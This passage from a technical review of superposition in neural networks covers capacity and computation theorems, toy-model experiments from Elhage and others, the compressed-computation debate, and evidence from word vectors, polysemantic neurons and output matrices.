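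So worst-case theorems greatly understate how well linear reading can work on typical combinations of features. How often real text contains combinations where it fails has to be measured. The assumption that features occur independently is clearly false for language, where related features tend to occur together.

The required accuracy matters too. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) points out that when there are far more features than dimensions (d), linear read-outs can't all have errors much smaller than 1/√d. Detecting whether a feature is present only requires the total interference to stay below the margin, so a model can detect features even when its read-outs are inexact.

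Garg and colleagues also show that similar feature directions need not interfere. Suppose each feature direction is the sum of its own component, of length 1, and a component of length 3 shared by all features. The cosine between any two feature directions is then about 0.9. A probe perpendicular to the shared component is unaffected by it and reads the features almost as if their directions were perpendicular. A high cosine between feature directions is therefore weak evidence of interference, unless the lengths of directions and probes are also limited.

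### Computing on overlapping features

A layer that computes new features from overlapping ones has to suppress interference, because it writes its errors back to the stream. Suppose a layer reads out each of the million features and writes the result, noise included, along a new random direction. The 50 active features contribute a vector of length about 7. The absent features have read-outs of only about 0.11 each, but together they add a vector of length about 110. The noise at the next read-out would be about 1.7, larger than the signal.

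Setting small read-outs to zero would prevent this. But doing so separately for each feature would take a million neurons, one per feature, so superposition in the neurons would not reduce the number needed. The theory of computation in superposition concerns how few neurons are enough.

Most of the theory concerns logical AND. For example, a layer might compute "plural subject" from "plural" and "subject". A single neuron can do this with ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which is 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 if either is missing. Interference makes this harder because the noise in the two read-outs combines. If the model of width 4,096 tested whether the read-outs of each pair of features add up to more than 1.5, it would produce about 34,000 false positives, compared with only three for single features. In nearly all of these pairs, only one of the two features is present.

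Li and colleagues calculate the width at which such errors disappear. For 50 active features out of a million, their formulas give between about 9,300 and 14,200 dimensions, depending on the threshold and on whether the expected number of errors must vanish or only the probability of any error. The second requirement can be easier to meet because one unusually high read-out causes errors in many pairs that contain that feature, so a few bad cases can dominate the expected number. These results still allow a separate neuron for every pair.

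*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes a network in which pairs of features share neurons. Each neuron receives a small random subset of the features and outputs the number of active ones minus 1, or 0 if none are active. The average output of all neurons that receive two particular features indicates whether both are active.

Suppose 20 neurons receive both "plural" and "subject". If both features are active, each neuron outputs at least 1, so their average is at least 1. If only "plural" is active, along with an unrelated feature that one of the 20 neurons also receives, that neuron outputs 1 and the others output 0, so the average is 0.05. Such coincidences are rare because features are sparse, and averaging reduces the errors they cause. *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes this principle as the reuse of weights for unrelated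 calculations.

Hänni and colleagues use this method to make the ANDs of all pairs of m features readable with about m^(2/3) neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors, even when the inputs are themselves in superposition. For a million features, that is about 10,000 neurons, compared with 500 billion if each pair had its own neuron. They then insert layers that correct accumulated error so the computation can continue through many layers. This lets a network of width d imitate a logical circuit of width about d^1.5, again ignoring logarithmic factors, as long as few features are active at every stage. For d = 4,096, the circuit's width would be about 262,000. Researchers have since tested language models for this kind of error correction by perturbing their activations.

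Hänni and colleagues also show why later layers may be unable to use a feature that a linear probe can detect. A probe may separate present from absent features by an arbitrarily small margin. Suppose a feature's read-out can be anywhere from 0.51 to 5 when it is present and is 0.49 or less when it is absent. Two weakly present features can then add up to 1.02, while one strongly present feature and one absent feature can add up to more than 5, so a neuron that adds the two read-outs can't detect that both are present. Hänni and colleagues prove that for some sets of separable features, no MLP layer can make the AND separable. They therefore require each read-out to be within ε of 0 or 1, which allows features to be combined.

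### A limit on how much a layer can compute

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove a lower bound on the bits of parameters a network needs by counting possible rearrangements of features. A million features can be rearranged in a million factorial ways, and specifying one of them takes about 18.5 million bits. A network whose parameters can be set to perform any of these rearrangements needs at least that many bits of parameters. If the parameters form one square matrix with 8 bits per entry, the matrix must have at least about 1,500 rows.

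In general, computing m′ features this way requires on the order of m′ log m′ bits of parameters, even if some errors are allowed and whatever the architecture. With a constant number of bits per parameter and square weight matrices, that means on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons, so n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. Computation therefore limits how many features a model can use far more tightly than storage does, since the number of nearly perpendicular directions available for storing features grows exponentially with width.

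Adler and Shavit also construct networks that compute any chosen set of m′ pairwise ANDs without error, using about √m′ log m′ neurons, close to the lower bound. The construction assumes a constant number of active inputs. With v active inputs, the number of neurons grows by a factor that includes 2ᵛ, which is 1,024 for ten inputs and about 10¹⁵ for fifty. So the construction is not efficient for the 50 active features of the earlier example, though a better one might be.

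Hänni and colleagues obtain 500 billion ANDs from far fewer neurons than the lower bound's formula would require. This doesn't contradict the bound, because their network always makes the same complete set of ANDs readable and its parameters don't have to specify which ones to compute. A later layer that uses a particular selection of them has to store that selection in its own weights.

### What the theorems leave open

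Constructions like these prove that networks with certain weights exist, but not that training finds those weights, which Shi and colleagues treat as an empirical question. The proofs also assume yes-or-no features and hold in the limit of very large networks, where logarithmic factors stop mattering. At realistic sizes those factors can be enormous. In the simplest of Hänni and colleagues' theorems, the number of neurons grows with the eighth power of log m, which is about 1.3 billion for a million features, before constants. The post *Circuits in Superposition* extends the framework from logic gates to many small neural networks packed into a larger one, which is closer to what a language model might contain but is still a construction.

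Hänni and colleagues give one reason to expect something similar in practice. They prove that a sufficiently wide MLP layer with random weights already makes all pairwise ANDs linearly readable, so training would not have to build the mechanism from scratch. The theorem also weakens a common kind of evidence, because if a probe can find "plural and subject" in an untrained network, finding it in a trained one does not show that the model learned to compute it.

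The lower bounds apply to trained networks, but only as a limit on what an architecture can do across a whole class of tasks. A model that learns one task with a regular structure may need far fewer parameters than the bounds for the whole class, and may not need superposition. The post *Computation in Superposition* describes small networks trained to match the first and last names of eight athletes. Some of them mixed superposition with encodings that avoid it. The post uses one of those encodings to build a network by hand that memorises any number of name pairs with two neurons and no superposition. Comparing the number of neurons with the number of memorised facts would wrongly class this network as an extreme case of superposition.

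## Small networks trained on known features

Nobody has a complete list of a language model's features, so researchers can't count them and compare the total with the model's width. In 2022 Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by making up the features. They generated random lists of numbers, treated each entry as the value of one feature, and trained small networks to compress each list into fewer dimensions and then rebuild it. Each feature's direction in such a network is a column of a weight matrix, so researchers can see which features the network stores and how much their directions overlap.

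### The model and its loss

The input x is a list of feature values. Each value is 0 with a fixed probability, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. A matrix W compresses the list to h = Wx, and the network rebuilds it as

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction of feature i, so h is the sum of these directions weighted by the feature values. Multiplying h by Wᵀ reads each feature with its own direction, and b adds a constant, called a bias, to each read-out. Training adjusts W and b to minimise the average of

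Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where the importance Iᵢ determines how much an error on feature i counts.

The experiment tests whether training makes directions overlap when there are more features than dimensions. It can't test the additivity claim, because defining h = Wx already assumes it. It also can't test accumulation across layers, because the network has no sequence of layers.

In the basic experiment, the network has 20 features and 5 dimensions, and each feature is 0.7 times as important as the one before. A linear version of the network, without the ReLU, stores the five most important features at right angles and discards the rest, however sparse the features are. The ReLU network does the same if all features are always active. As features become sparser, the ReLU network stores more than five and their directions overlap. The less important features overlap first, initially in pairs that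 point in opposite directions. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced these results.

### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case has two features and one dimension, so W consists of two numbers and h is one number. Suppose both features have importance 1, each is active with probability p independently of the other, and the biases are 0.

With W = [1, 0], the network stores feature 1 perfectly and discards feature 2. The error is x₂ whenever feature 2 is active. A random number between 0 and 1 has a mean square of 1/3, so the loss is p/3.

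With W = [1, −1], h = x₁ − x₂. If only feature 1 is active, with value 0.8, the read-outs are 0.8 and −0.8. The ReLU turns the second into 0, so both outputs are correct. The outputs are wrong only when both features are active. For values 0.8 and 0.3, h is 0.5 and the outputs are 0.5 and 0, so each is too low by 0.3, the smaller of the two values. The mean square of the smaller value is 1/6. Both outputs have this error, and the two features are active together with probability p², so the loss is p²/3.

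The loss from discarding a feature is therefore proportional to p, while the loss from sharing the dimension is proportional to p². At p = 0.1 the losses are 0.033 and 0.0033. The network that discards feature 2 can lower its loss to p/3 − p²/4 by using its bias to output that feature's average value. The opposite pair still has the lower loss whenever p is below 4/7.

This advantage depends on the ReLU. Without it, the weights [1, −1] give outputs x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁, at least one of which is wrong whenever either feature is active. The loss is then 2p/3, twice that of discarding one feature, at every level of sparsity. Elhage and colleagues describe training as a balance between interference and feature benefit, which is the reduction in loss from storing another feature. In a linear network, storing more features than there are dimensions is never worthwhile.

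If feature 2 has importance I < 1, the opposite pair beats W = [1, 0] only when p < 2I/(1 + I). If feature 2 is a tenth as important as feature 1, p must be below 0.18. When p is higher, storing feature 2 interferes too much with feature 1.

### What the negative bias does

A ReLU removes negative interference, but when more features share a space, some interference is usually positive. When five feature directions form a regular pentagon in a plane, a feature active at value 1 gives each of its two neighbours a read-out of 0.31. A bias of −0.31 would remove this interference but would also lower the correct read-out from 1 to 0.69.

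The network can compensate with longer feature directions. If their length is 1.20 instead of 1, every inner product grows by a factor of 1.45, and a bias of −0.45 then leaves read-outs of 1 for the active feature and 0 for the others. Weak features are still distorted, and one with value 0.5 is read out as 0.28. The trained networks used a smaller bias, which reduces this distortion but leaves a little positive interference. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* notes that in several such experiments, including some by other groups, training gives all features roughly the same small negative bias.

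This arrangement works best when only one feature is active. Elhage and colleagues split the loss into terms by the number of active features in the input. As features become sparser, the terms for zero and one active feature dominate. When one feature is active, negative interference adds nothing to the loss, which explains why training favours directions at wide angles to each other.

### Sharp transitions

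To see when features share a dimension, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one dimension. They varied the importance of the second feature from 0.1 to 10 and the probability that features are active from 1 down to 0.01. For each setting, they trained ten networks and averaged the results after discarding the worst. Depending on the setting, the network stores only the first feature, only the second, or both in opposite directions. The boundaries between these regions are fairly sharp. If one compares only the fixed arrangements [1, 0], [0, 1] and [1, −1], their loss curves cross, so the best arrangement changes abruptly.

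Tom McGrath of DeepMind then calculated the loss for all possible weights, leaving out the biases, and found that the best weights change gradually from one arrangement to another between some regions. He also found another arrangement, in which both weights are about 0.71. It occurs when the features are dense and both are important, and it makes them indistinguishable in the network. Researchers at Redwood Research found that the boundaries are quite different with other activation functions.

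Larger networks also show a gradual transition. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the same model on 10,000 equally important features, with an average of 50 active at a time. In narrow networks, the features fall into two groups, one with directions of ordinary length and one with directions of nearly zero length, although all the features are statistically identical. The share of stored features rises continuously with width until the network stores all of them. Even before that point, the network stores more features than it has dimensions.

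Guo and colleagues explain this by comparing the loss from storing a feature with the loss from omitting it. Omitting a feature adds the same loss at any width, but storing it adds less in a wider network because interference is weaker. The width at which the network stores every feature grows like k log(m/k) for k active features out of m, as in compressed sensing.

### Fractions of a dimension

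Elhage and colleagues next measured how much of a dimension each feature occupies. They define the dimensionality of feature i as

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length 1. The sum includes feature i itself, so a stored feature at right angles to all others has D = 1. A feature with an exact opposite has D = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2.

They trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions at different levels of sparsity. Most features did not take arbitrary values of D but clustered at a few fractions, each of which corresponds to a regular arrangement:

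| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Sum of squared overlaps, for length 1 | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 1 + 2 × 0.25 = 1.5 | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 1 + 3 × 0.11 = 1.33 | 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 1 + 2 × 0.10 + 2 × 0.65 = 2.5 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 2.67 | 3/8 |

A square antiprism is a cube with one face twisted by 45 degrees. In each row, D times the number of features equals the number of dimensions. Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem in physics, which is to find how electric charges arrange themselves on a sphere when they repel each other. The shapes match because, under simplifying assumptions, the interference part of the loss is also lower when points are spread out over a sphere.

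A layer with 30 dimensions can contain many of these shapes in subspaces at right angles to one another, so features in different shapes don't interfere. For example, five features in three dimensions form a triangle and an opposite pair. Each feature in the triangle has a dimensionality of 2/3 and each feature in the pair has 1/2, instead of all five having 3/5.

Unequal features distort the shapes. When Elhage and colleagues made one feature of a pentagon more frequent, the other four moved away from it. When they made that feature rare enough, the network stopped representing it, and the other four formed two opposite pairs. During training, the fraction of a dimension each feature occupied changed in jumps, and at least some of these jumps coincided with sudden drops in the loss.

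Superposition also made the networks easier to attack. When features overlap, an attacker can change the output for one feature without changing that feature itself, because small changes to many other features add up. Elhage and colleagues found that vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed and closely followed the number of features per dimension.

They suspected that the geometry was partly a peculiarity of their model, and later work supports this. Shi and colleagues report that a similar model with a quadratic activation tends to put all overlapping features into one large block instead of many small shapes. Guo and colleagues predicted the number of stored features and the loss fairly accurately by treating the directions as random. Features overlap in all these versions of the model, but they form polygons only in some.

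### Features that occur together

The experimenters chose the features, the sparsity and the loss, and each choice affects whether directions overlap. The results therefore show that ordinary training can produce superposition, but not that language has features that would produce it. Of these choices, making features occur independently fits language least.

Elhage and colleagues trained networks on features with simple correlations. When there was room, the networks stored features that occur together in directions at right angles to each other. With less room, they placed those directions close together, and with still less, they merged two such features into one direction, which represents their sum and loses their difference. Features that never occur together tended to point in opposite directions, since they can't interfere with each other.

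Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, replaced the random lists with real text from Wikipedia. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in the WikiText-103 dataset, leaving out words such as "the" and "of". For each stretch of 20 lines or paragraphs, they recorded a 1 for every word that appeared and a 0 for the rest, which gave about 1.6 million training examples. They used the same network as Elhage and colleagues, but each feature is the presence of a particular word, such as "January", "Christmas" or "Beatles", and the features occur together as the words do in the text.

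In this setting, interference can help. Suppose two features always have the same value x, and the network gives both a weight of about 0.71 in a single dimension. The hidden value h is then about 1.41x, and each read-out is 0.71 × 1.41x ≈ x, the correct value. Half of each read-out comes from the feature itself and half from its partner. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference. The arrangement fails if the features occur separately. If only feature 1 is present, with value 1, both read-outs are about 0.5 instead of 1 and 0.

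If the values of many features vary in only d independent ways, a linear network with d dimensions can rebuild all of them exactly, even though many of their directions overlap. Word occurrences in text come close to this, because a few hundred broad patterns, such as sport or medicine, account for much of the variation. A ReLU and a negative bias can then remove part of the remaining error.

A tight bottleneck, with far fewer dimensions than features, pushes the networks towards this solution. So does weight decay, a common training penalty on the sum of squared weights. Filtering out interference with a ReLU requires each stored feature to have a direction of length about 1, so storing 10,000 words that way takes squared weights that sum to about 10,000. A linear projection onto 1,000 dimensions needs a sum of only 1,000.

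Prieto and colleagues first tested this on 12 artificial features arranged in a cycle, so that neighbours often occur together. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU network arranged the features in the same cycle as a linear network does. With six or more, it arranged them in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and with 12 it gave every feature its own dimension.

### Clusters, and a circle of months

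With 200 dimensions, the directions for the 10,000 words formed clusters by meaning, such as sports, verbs and personal names. The clusters faded at 800 dimensions but reappeared when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay. Within the science cluster, words about medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology each had their own region.

Even words whose values the network reconstructed poorly, with less than 30% of their variance explained, lay near related words, so clusters like these do not show that the network stores each word well. A network that has learned where weather words lie can place "barometer" among them before it has enough room to distinguish that word from the others.

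The directions for the months form a circle in a network with 1,000 dimensions. This circle reproduces one in Wikipedia's month counts. "January" appears with "December" and "February" more often than with "August", and plotting the months along the two main patterns of variation in the counts gives a circle. "Christmas" lies near "December", so "December" raises the read-out for "Christmas". If a text lists all the months, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancel. The days of the week form a similar circle in networks trained on web pages.

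When "Christmas" appears alone, the network outputs only about 0.2 for it instead of 1. In 81% of the held-out texts that contain the word, interference from other words brings the output closer to 1. The share is also 81% for "Beatles", whose output is almost zero when no related word is present. When related words appear without "Beatles", the negative bias and the ReLU mostly prevent a false signal. The read-out for a rare word can therefore depend heavily on its context. In a language model, where nobody knows the true features, it would be hard to tell such a read-out from one that responds to the word alone.

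Prieto and colleagues found similar results in a small transformer trained to predict, at every position, which words had already appeared in the text. Its token vectors clustered by meaning, and those for the months formed a circle. But this task closely matches the bag-of-words setting, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary next-word prediction has the same effect.

Meaningful shapes can also arise without correlations between features. In another experiment, a network learned to predict the compass direction from one American city to another. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so no pair occurred more often than any other. Yet a linear probe could read the coordinates of unseen cities from their vectors, explaining 98% of the variance. The vectors form a map because the task requires latitude and longitude. So a circle or a map in a model's activations is not by itself a sign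 of superposition.

### Linear and nonlinear superposition

Prieto and colleagues distinguish linear from nonlinear superposition. A feature is in linear superposition if its direction overlaps with others but a linear decoder can still recover its value accurately, and in nonlinear superposition if only a nonlinear decoder can.

The months are in linear superposition. No two of their directions are at right angles, yet a decoder without a ReLU explains 98% of the variance in their values. The pair of features in opposite directions along one dimension is in nonlinear superposition. Shi and colleagues calculate how much variance a decoder can explain for such a pair when each feature is either 0 or 1. The best linear decoder explains exactly half of each feature's variance, however sparse the features are. A decoder with a ReLU explains a share of 1 − p/(1 − p), where p is the probability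 that each feature is active. This is 99% when p is 0.01.

A poor linear fit therefore doesn't show that a feature is missing. A yes-or-no probe, whose cut-off serves the same purpose as the ReLU, can do better here, since h > 0.5 correctly detects feature 1 unless feature 2 is also active.

One network can contain both linear and nonlinear superposition. In the network with 800 dimensions, Prieto and colleagues counted a feature as recovered if a decoder reached a score of 0.5. The 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition and 4,073 others were in nonlinear superposition. Together, these were fewer than half of the 10,000 words.

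### Computing absolute values

Elhage and colleagues also tested whether a layer can compute with features that share neurons, rather than only store them. They first tried adding a ReLU to the hidden layer of the storage network. The ReLU didn't help that layer, and the trained networks bypassed it, for example by using positive biases to keep all neurons in the range where a ReLU has no effect.

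Elhage and colleagues trained a network to output the absolute value of every feature, a task that requires the ReLU. Feature values lie between −1 and 1. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the direct method uses two neurons per feature. A layer with 40 neurons could handle 20 features this way, but they gave it 100. Each neuron served one feature when the features were dense, but when they were sparse, neurons served several, and the layer approximated the absolute value of more features than it had neurons.

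They traced the method in one small network. A neuron there receives two features with unequal weights, for example

neuron = ReLU(2x₁ − ½x₂)

and passes half its activation to output 1 and twice its activation to output 2. If x₂ = −1 and x₁ = 0, the neuron's activation is 0.5. Output 2 receives 1, which is correct, and output 1 receives a harmless 0.25. If x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the activation is 2. Output 1 correctly receives 1, but output 2 receives 4 when it should be 0. A second neuron responds in exactly this case and pushes output 2 below zero, where the final ReLU removes the error.

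This is direct evidence that training can find a way to compute in superposition. It does not measure how much the layer gains from doing so, because changing the sparsity also changes the task, so losses at different sparsity levels are not comparable.

### The dispute over compressed computation

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), Dan Braun and colleagues trained a layer of 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. The simplest solution handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the other 50. The trained network had a lower loss than this solution, so it appeared to compute more functions than it had neurons. Braun and colleagues called this compressed computation, but they were cautious about equating it with computation in superposition because they suspected that their solutions depended less on sparsity than expected.

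In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) traced the advantage to an unintended part of the task. The original network placed its 100 features along random directions in a residual stream of width 1,000. Such directions typically overlap by about 0.03, so reading a feature back from the stream also picks up a little of the other 99. The desired output was x + ReLU(x), but the residual connection supplied x with these errors added. The neurons could therefore lower the loss by correcting the errors instead of computing more ReLUs.

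Bhagat and colleagues showed that the task is equivalent to training a plain layer on the target ReLU(x) + Mx, where the matrix M contains the errors, so they could change M directly. When they set M to zero, sparse features no longer gave the network any advantage over the simple solution. A network trained with the errors also returned to the simple solution's loss as soon as training continued without the errors. Larger errors increased the advantage, up to a typical size of about 0.03. The neurons mostly read and wrote along the 50 strongest directions of M.

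These tests leave little doubt that the errors are necessary for the advantage, but the mechanism is not fully clear. Weights that Bhagat and colleagues built by hand from M also beat the simple solution, but by less than the trained network did. Shi and colleagues point out that the curves come from single training runs.

### The choice of loss

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the residual connection, which also removed the unintended errors. Under squared error, the network still learned half of the 100 features and ignored the rest. When they used the fourth power of the error instead, the same 50 neurons learned all 100 about equally well.

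To see why the power matters, suppose that a network can have either an error of 1 on half the features and none on the others, or an error of 0.8 on every feature. The average squared errors are 0.5 and 0.64, so ignoring half the features gives the lower loss. The average fourth powers are 0.5 and 0.41, so sharing the neurons gives the lower loss. In the experiment, networks trained with each tested power above 2, from 2.5 to 8, spread the error evenly.

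In the resulting network, each feature activates its own combination of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to the combinations of 10 to 12 features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this by moving the activations that one feature produces to another feature's neurons. For every pair with combinations of the same size, the strongest output then switched to the second feature. A network rebuilt from the list of combinations and just three numbers has 1.13 times the trained network's loss, while the simple solution has about 28 times.

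The combinations resemble those in the construction by Hänni and colleagues, in which pairs of features share small random groups of neurons. The match is only partial because this network computes ReLUs of continuous values instead of logical ANDs and has no error-correcting layers. Its outputs are also systematically too small, which limits the interference that active features cause in the outputs of inactive ones.

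*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* compared the two losses in 400 other small networks and found a similarly large effect. With the fourth-power loss, the average squared interference under the best linear read-out was within 0.02% of the theoretical minimum. With squared error, it was 19 to 32 times the minimum.

Neurons can share features under squared error, as they did in Elhage and colleagues' absolute-value experiment. The compressed-computation network may behave differently because its outputs are linear, while theirs pass through a ReLU, which removes negative interference. Developers train language models with a third loss, based on the probability the model assigns to the correct next token. So these experiments can't settle whether the layers of a language model compute in superposition.

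## Overlap observed in word vectors, neurons and weights

Researchers had no list of a language model's features, so they looked for overlap in units they could identify: vectors for single words, individual neurons, and connections between tokens. Most of what they found fits the superposition hypothesis, but much of it would look the same without superposition.

### Analogies between word vectors

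Programs such as word2vec and GloVe, which predate transformers, give each word one fixed vector, often with 300 entries, learned from which words occur near one another. The gender and number directions that Mikolov and colleagues found in 2013 appear as constant differences between such vectors. In the best-known example, the word closest to king − man + woman is "queen".

Such analogies test additivity. If the vectors for "king" and "queen" differ only by a gender direction, and those for "man" and "woman" differ by that same direction, then king + woman equals queen + man. The vectors for red squares and blue circles had to meet the same condition.

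In a standard analogy test, a program answers "a is to b as c is to what?" by computing c − a + b and choosing the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the result, excluding a, b and c. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe's published accuracy was 75% on the original benchmark but below 30% on a broader one. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016) introduced the broader benchmark in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*. They trained GloVe on five billion words and ran both tests. It scored 80.4% on the original and 28.5% on theirs, so the drop came from the questions rather than from worse vectors.

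The old test relied heavily on relations that word vectors capture well. Two of its five semantic categories, with 57% of the semantic questions, ask about countries and their capitals. The new test has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each. Gladkova and colleagues give detailed results for vectors made by compressing a table of word co-occurrences to 1,000 dimensions. Accuracy was 77% for capitals and 71% for regular plurals, but 16% for exact synonyms and zero for pairs such as "life" and "lifeless" or "fox" and "den". GloVe vectors did well and badly on much the same categories.

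Lee and colleagues conclude that whether researchers observe a linear representation depends on the model, the test and the relation. They cite a similar result in transformers, where researchers found linear representations for relations whose words often occur together, such as country and capital, but not for those whose words occur together less often, such as company and chief executive.

Other methods can recover some relations that a constant difference misses, so a low score doesn't show that the information is absent. A high score supports additivity for one relation, but not superposition.

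### Several senses in one vector

Ambiguous words gave the first evidence of more directions than dimensions. "Tie" can mean a piece of clothing, a drawn match or the act of fastening something, yet it gets only one vector. According to Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, that vector is approximately

v_tie ≈ α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + α₃v₃

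Here v₁ is the vector the clothing sense would have received if the corpus had used a separate word for it. The weight α₁ is the share of occurrences of "tie" with this sense.

In the statistical model of text that Arora and colleagues use, a word's vector is a fixed linear function of the average vector of its surroundings. If three quarters of the uses of "tie" concern clothing and one quarter concern sport, the average surroundings of "tie" are three quarters of the clothing average plus one quarter of the sport average. Because the function is linear, the vector for "tie" combines the vectors for its two senses in the same proportions.

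To test this, they made artificial ambiguous words by picking random pairs of words and replacing both words in each pair with a single new token. They then trained a vector for each new token while holding the other vectors fixed. The original vectors of the two words served as known sense vectors. With ten pairs, the cosine between the trained vector and the predicted sum was about 0.9. It was still above 0.7 when the pairs covered about 90% of the vocabulary. A cosine of 0.9 means that the prediction accounts for about 81% of the vector's squared length, so the weighted sum describes the vector well but not exactly.

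For real words, they built a vector for each sense from its definition and example sentences in the dictionary database WordNet. The average cosine between a word's vector and the closest weighted sum of its sense vectors was between 0.72 and 0.76, depending on the type of word vector. For random vectors in 300 dimensions and three senses, it would be about 0.1. Random vectors are an easy baseline to beat, however, because a word and its definitions share a subject whether or not the word's vector is a sum of its sense vectors.

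Recovering the sense vectors is harder than checking them, because the equation for "tie" has infinitely many solutions when they are unknown. Arora and colleagues therefore solved for all words together, searching for about 2,000 directions such that every word vector is close to a weighted sum of at most five of them. Since there are far fewer directions than words, each direction has to be used for many words, which limits the possible solutions. For example, the direction for the clothing sense of "tie" also has to help describe "trousers" and "blouse". This technique, called sparse coding, is a forerunner of the sparse autoencoders that researchers now apply to transformers.

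For "tie", the method returned five directions, which can be identified by the words closest to them:

| Direction | Closest words |
|---|---|
| 1 | trousers, blouse, waistcoat |
| 2 | season, teams, winning |
| 3 | scoreline, goalless, equaliser |
| 4 | wires, cables, wiring |
| 5 | operatic, soprano, mezzo |

The fifth direction is a mistake, and the method was often wrong in the last one or two. It was also tested on 200 ambiguous words, selecting each word's true senses from a list of 20. When it selected four, 65% of the selections were correct, and it found 75% of the true senses. Graduate students who were not native speakers of English did about as well.

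Two thousand directions in 300 dimensions have to overlap. Arora and colleagues chose that number because runs from different random starting points found largely the same directions, and merging two sets and removing duplicates left about 2,000 again. If the directions were arbitrary, the merged set should have been nearly twice as large.

The word vector for "tie" contains all its senses in the same proportions wherever the word appears, whereas the feature values in a transformer's activations are supposed to depend on the text. For example, "he straightened his tie" should produce a strong clothing component and a weak sporting one. The result for word vectors is therefore, at most, a guide to the residual stream's starting vectors, before any layer has used the context.

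### Neurons that detect word pairs together

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) looked for superposition among the MLP neurons of seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used sparse linear probes, which could use only k neurons in a layer instead of all of them. To fit a probe, they recorded neuron activations for tokens with and without some property and kept the neurons whose average activation differed most between the two groups. For small k, an algorithm then found the best set of k neurons among these. For larger k, they fitted a probe, dropped the neurons with the smallest weights and repeated. With k = 1, the method finds the most informative neuron.

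Word pairs such as "social security" mean something different from their parts. The model receives the two words as separate tokens, so some layer has to combine them. Gurnee and colleagues trained probes to distinguish each of 21 such pairs from cases in which only one of its words appeared, and many single neurons did this almost perfectly. On a much larger sample of text, however, the same neurons also fired for many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven", presumably the start of "Covenant".

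A combination of neurons can be specific to a phrase even if no single neuron in it is. When Gurnee and colleagues summed the activations of three neurons that respond to "social security", the total separated this phrase almost perfectly from all other token combinations they observed. If each neuron fired for one word pair in a hundred, and the three sets of pairs were unrelated, all three neurons would fire together for only one pair in a million.

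Word pairs suit this arrangement especially well because only one pair can end at any given token, so the neurons never have to represent two pairs at once. This is the easiest case in the capacity theorems, with one active feature out of a very large number.

The weights of the Pythia models are consistent with superposition. Gurnee and colleagues worked out that an idealised layer that represents many word pairs with few neurons would have large input weights and strongly negative biases. In the Pythia models, this combination was most pronounced in roughly the first quarter of the layers.

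Some neurons in the middle layers instead seemed to have a single meaning, such as French text or code in the programming language Go. Setting a French neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model and by 0.2% in the largest, and barely changed the loss on other text. Gurnee and colleagues stress that it is hard to prove such a neuron has only one meaning, because that would require searching billions of tokens for rare exceptions.

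A probe can need several neurons even when each neuron has a single meaning. If a layer had one neuron for living people, one for women and one for football, a probe for living female footballers would fail with one neuron and succeed with three. Needing several neurons is therefore not by itself evidence of superposition, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. The case of "social security" is stronger evidence because they also saw the three neurons respond to unrelated inputs.

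Later work has weakened the inference from polysemantic neurons to superposition. Shi and colleagues note that nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from a shortage of neurons and how much from rotated features or accidents of training. They also cite a study in which random directions produced coherent-looking sets of top-activating examples about as often as neurons did.

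Detecting a word pair such as "social security" amounts to a logical AND of "the previous word is social" and "the current word is security". Given Hänni and colleagues' theorem about layers with random weights, an untrained network would be an important control. The theorem uses combinations of many neurons, so it doesn't directly explain why three neurons are enough. But the probe picked those three from thousands, and some trios will do well by luck among so many.

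Newer evidence also suggests that training can produce specific mechanisms for this kind of task. According to Shi and colleagues, Adler and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer networks on sets of ANDs and used the signs of the learned weights to identify how the networks route inputs to the right outputs. These networks were small and trained only on ANDs.

### Overlap in output matrices

A language model's output matrix has one row per vocabulary token. A vocabulary typically contains more than 50,000 tokens, while the rows of most models have at most a few thousand entries. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) measured how much these rows overlap. They propose that the overlap explains why a model's loss falls as a power of its size.

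Their prediction comes from a version of Elhage and colleagues' toy model with up to 10,240 features, some much more frequent than others. They varied the weight decay to control how many features the network stores. Positive weight decay shrinks the feature directions, and the network stores only the most frequent features. With negative weight decay, which they defined to push the length of every direction towards 1, the network stores all the features in overlapping directions.

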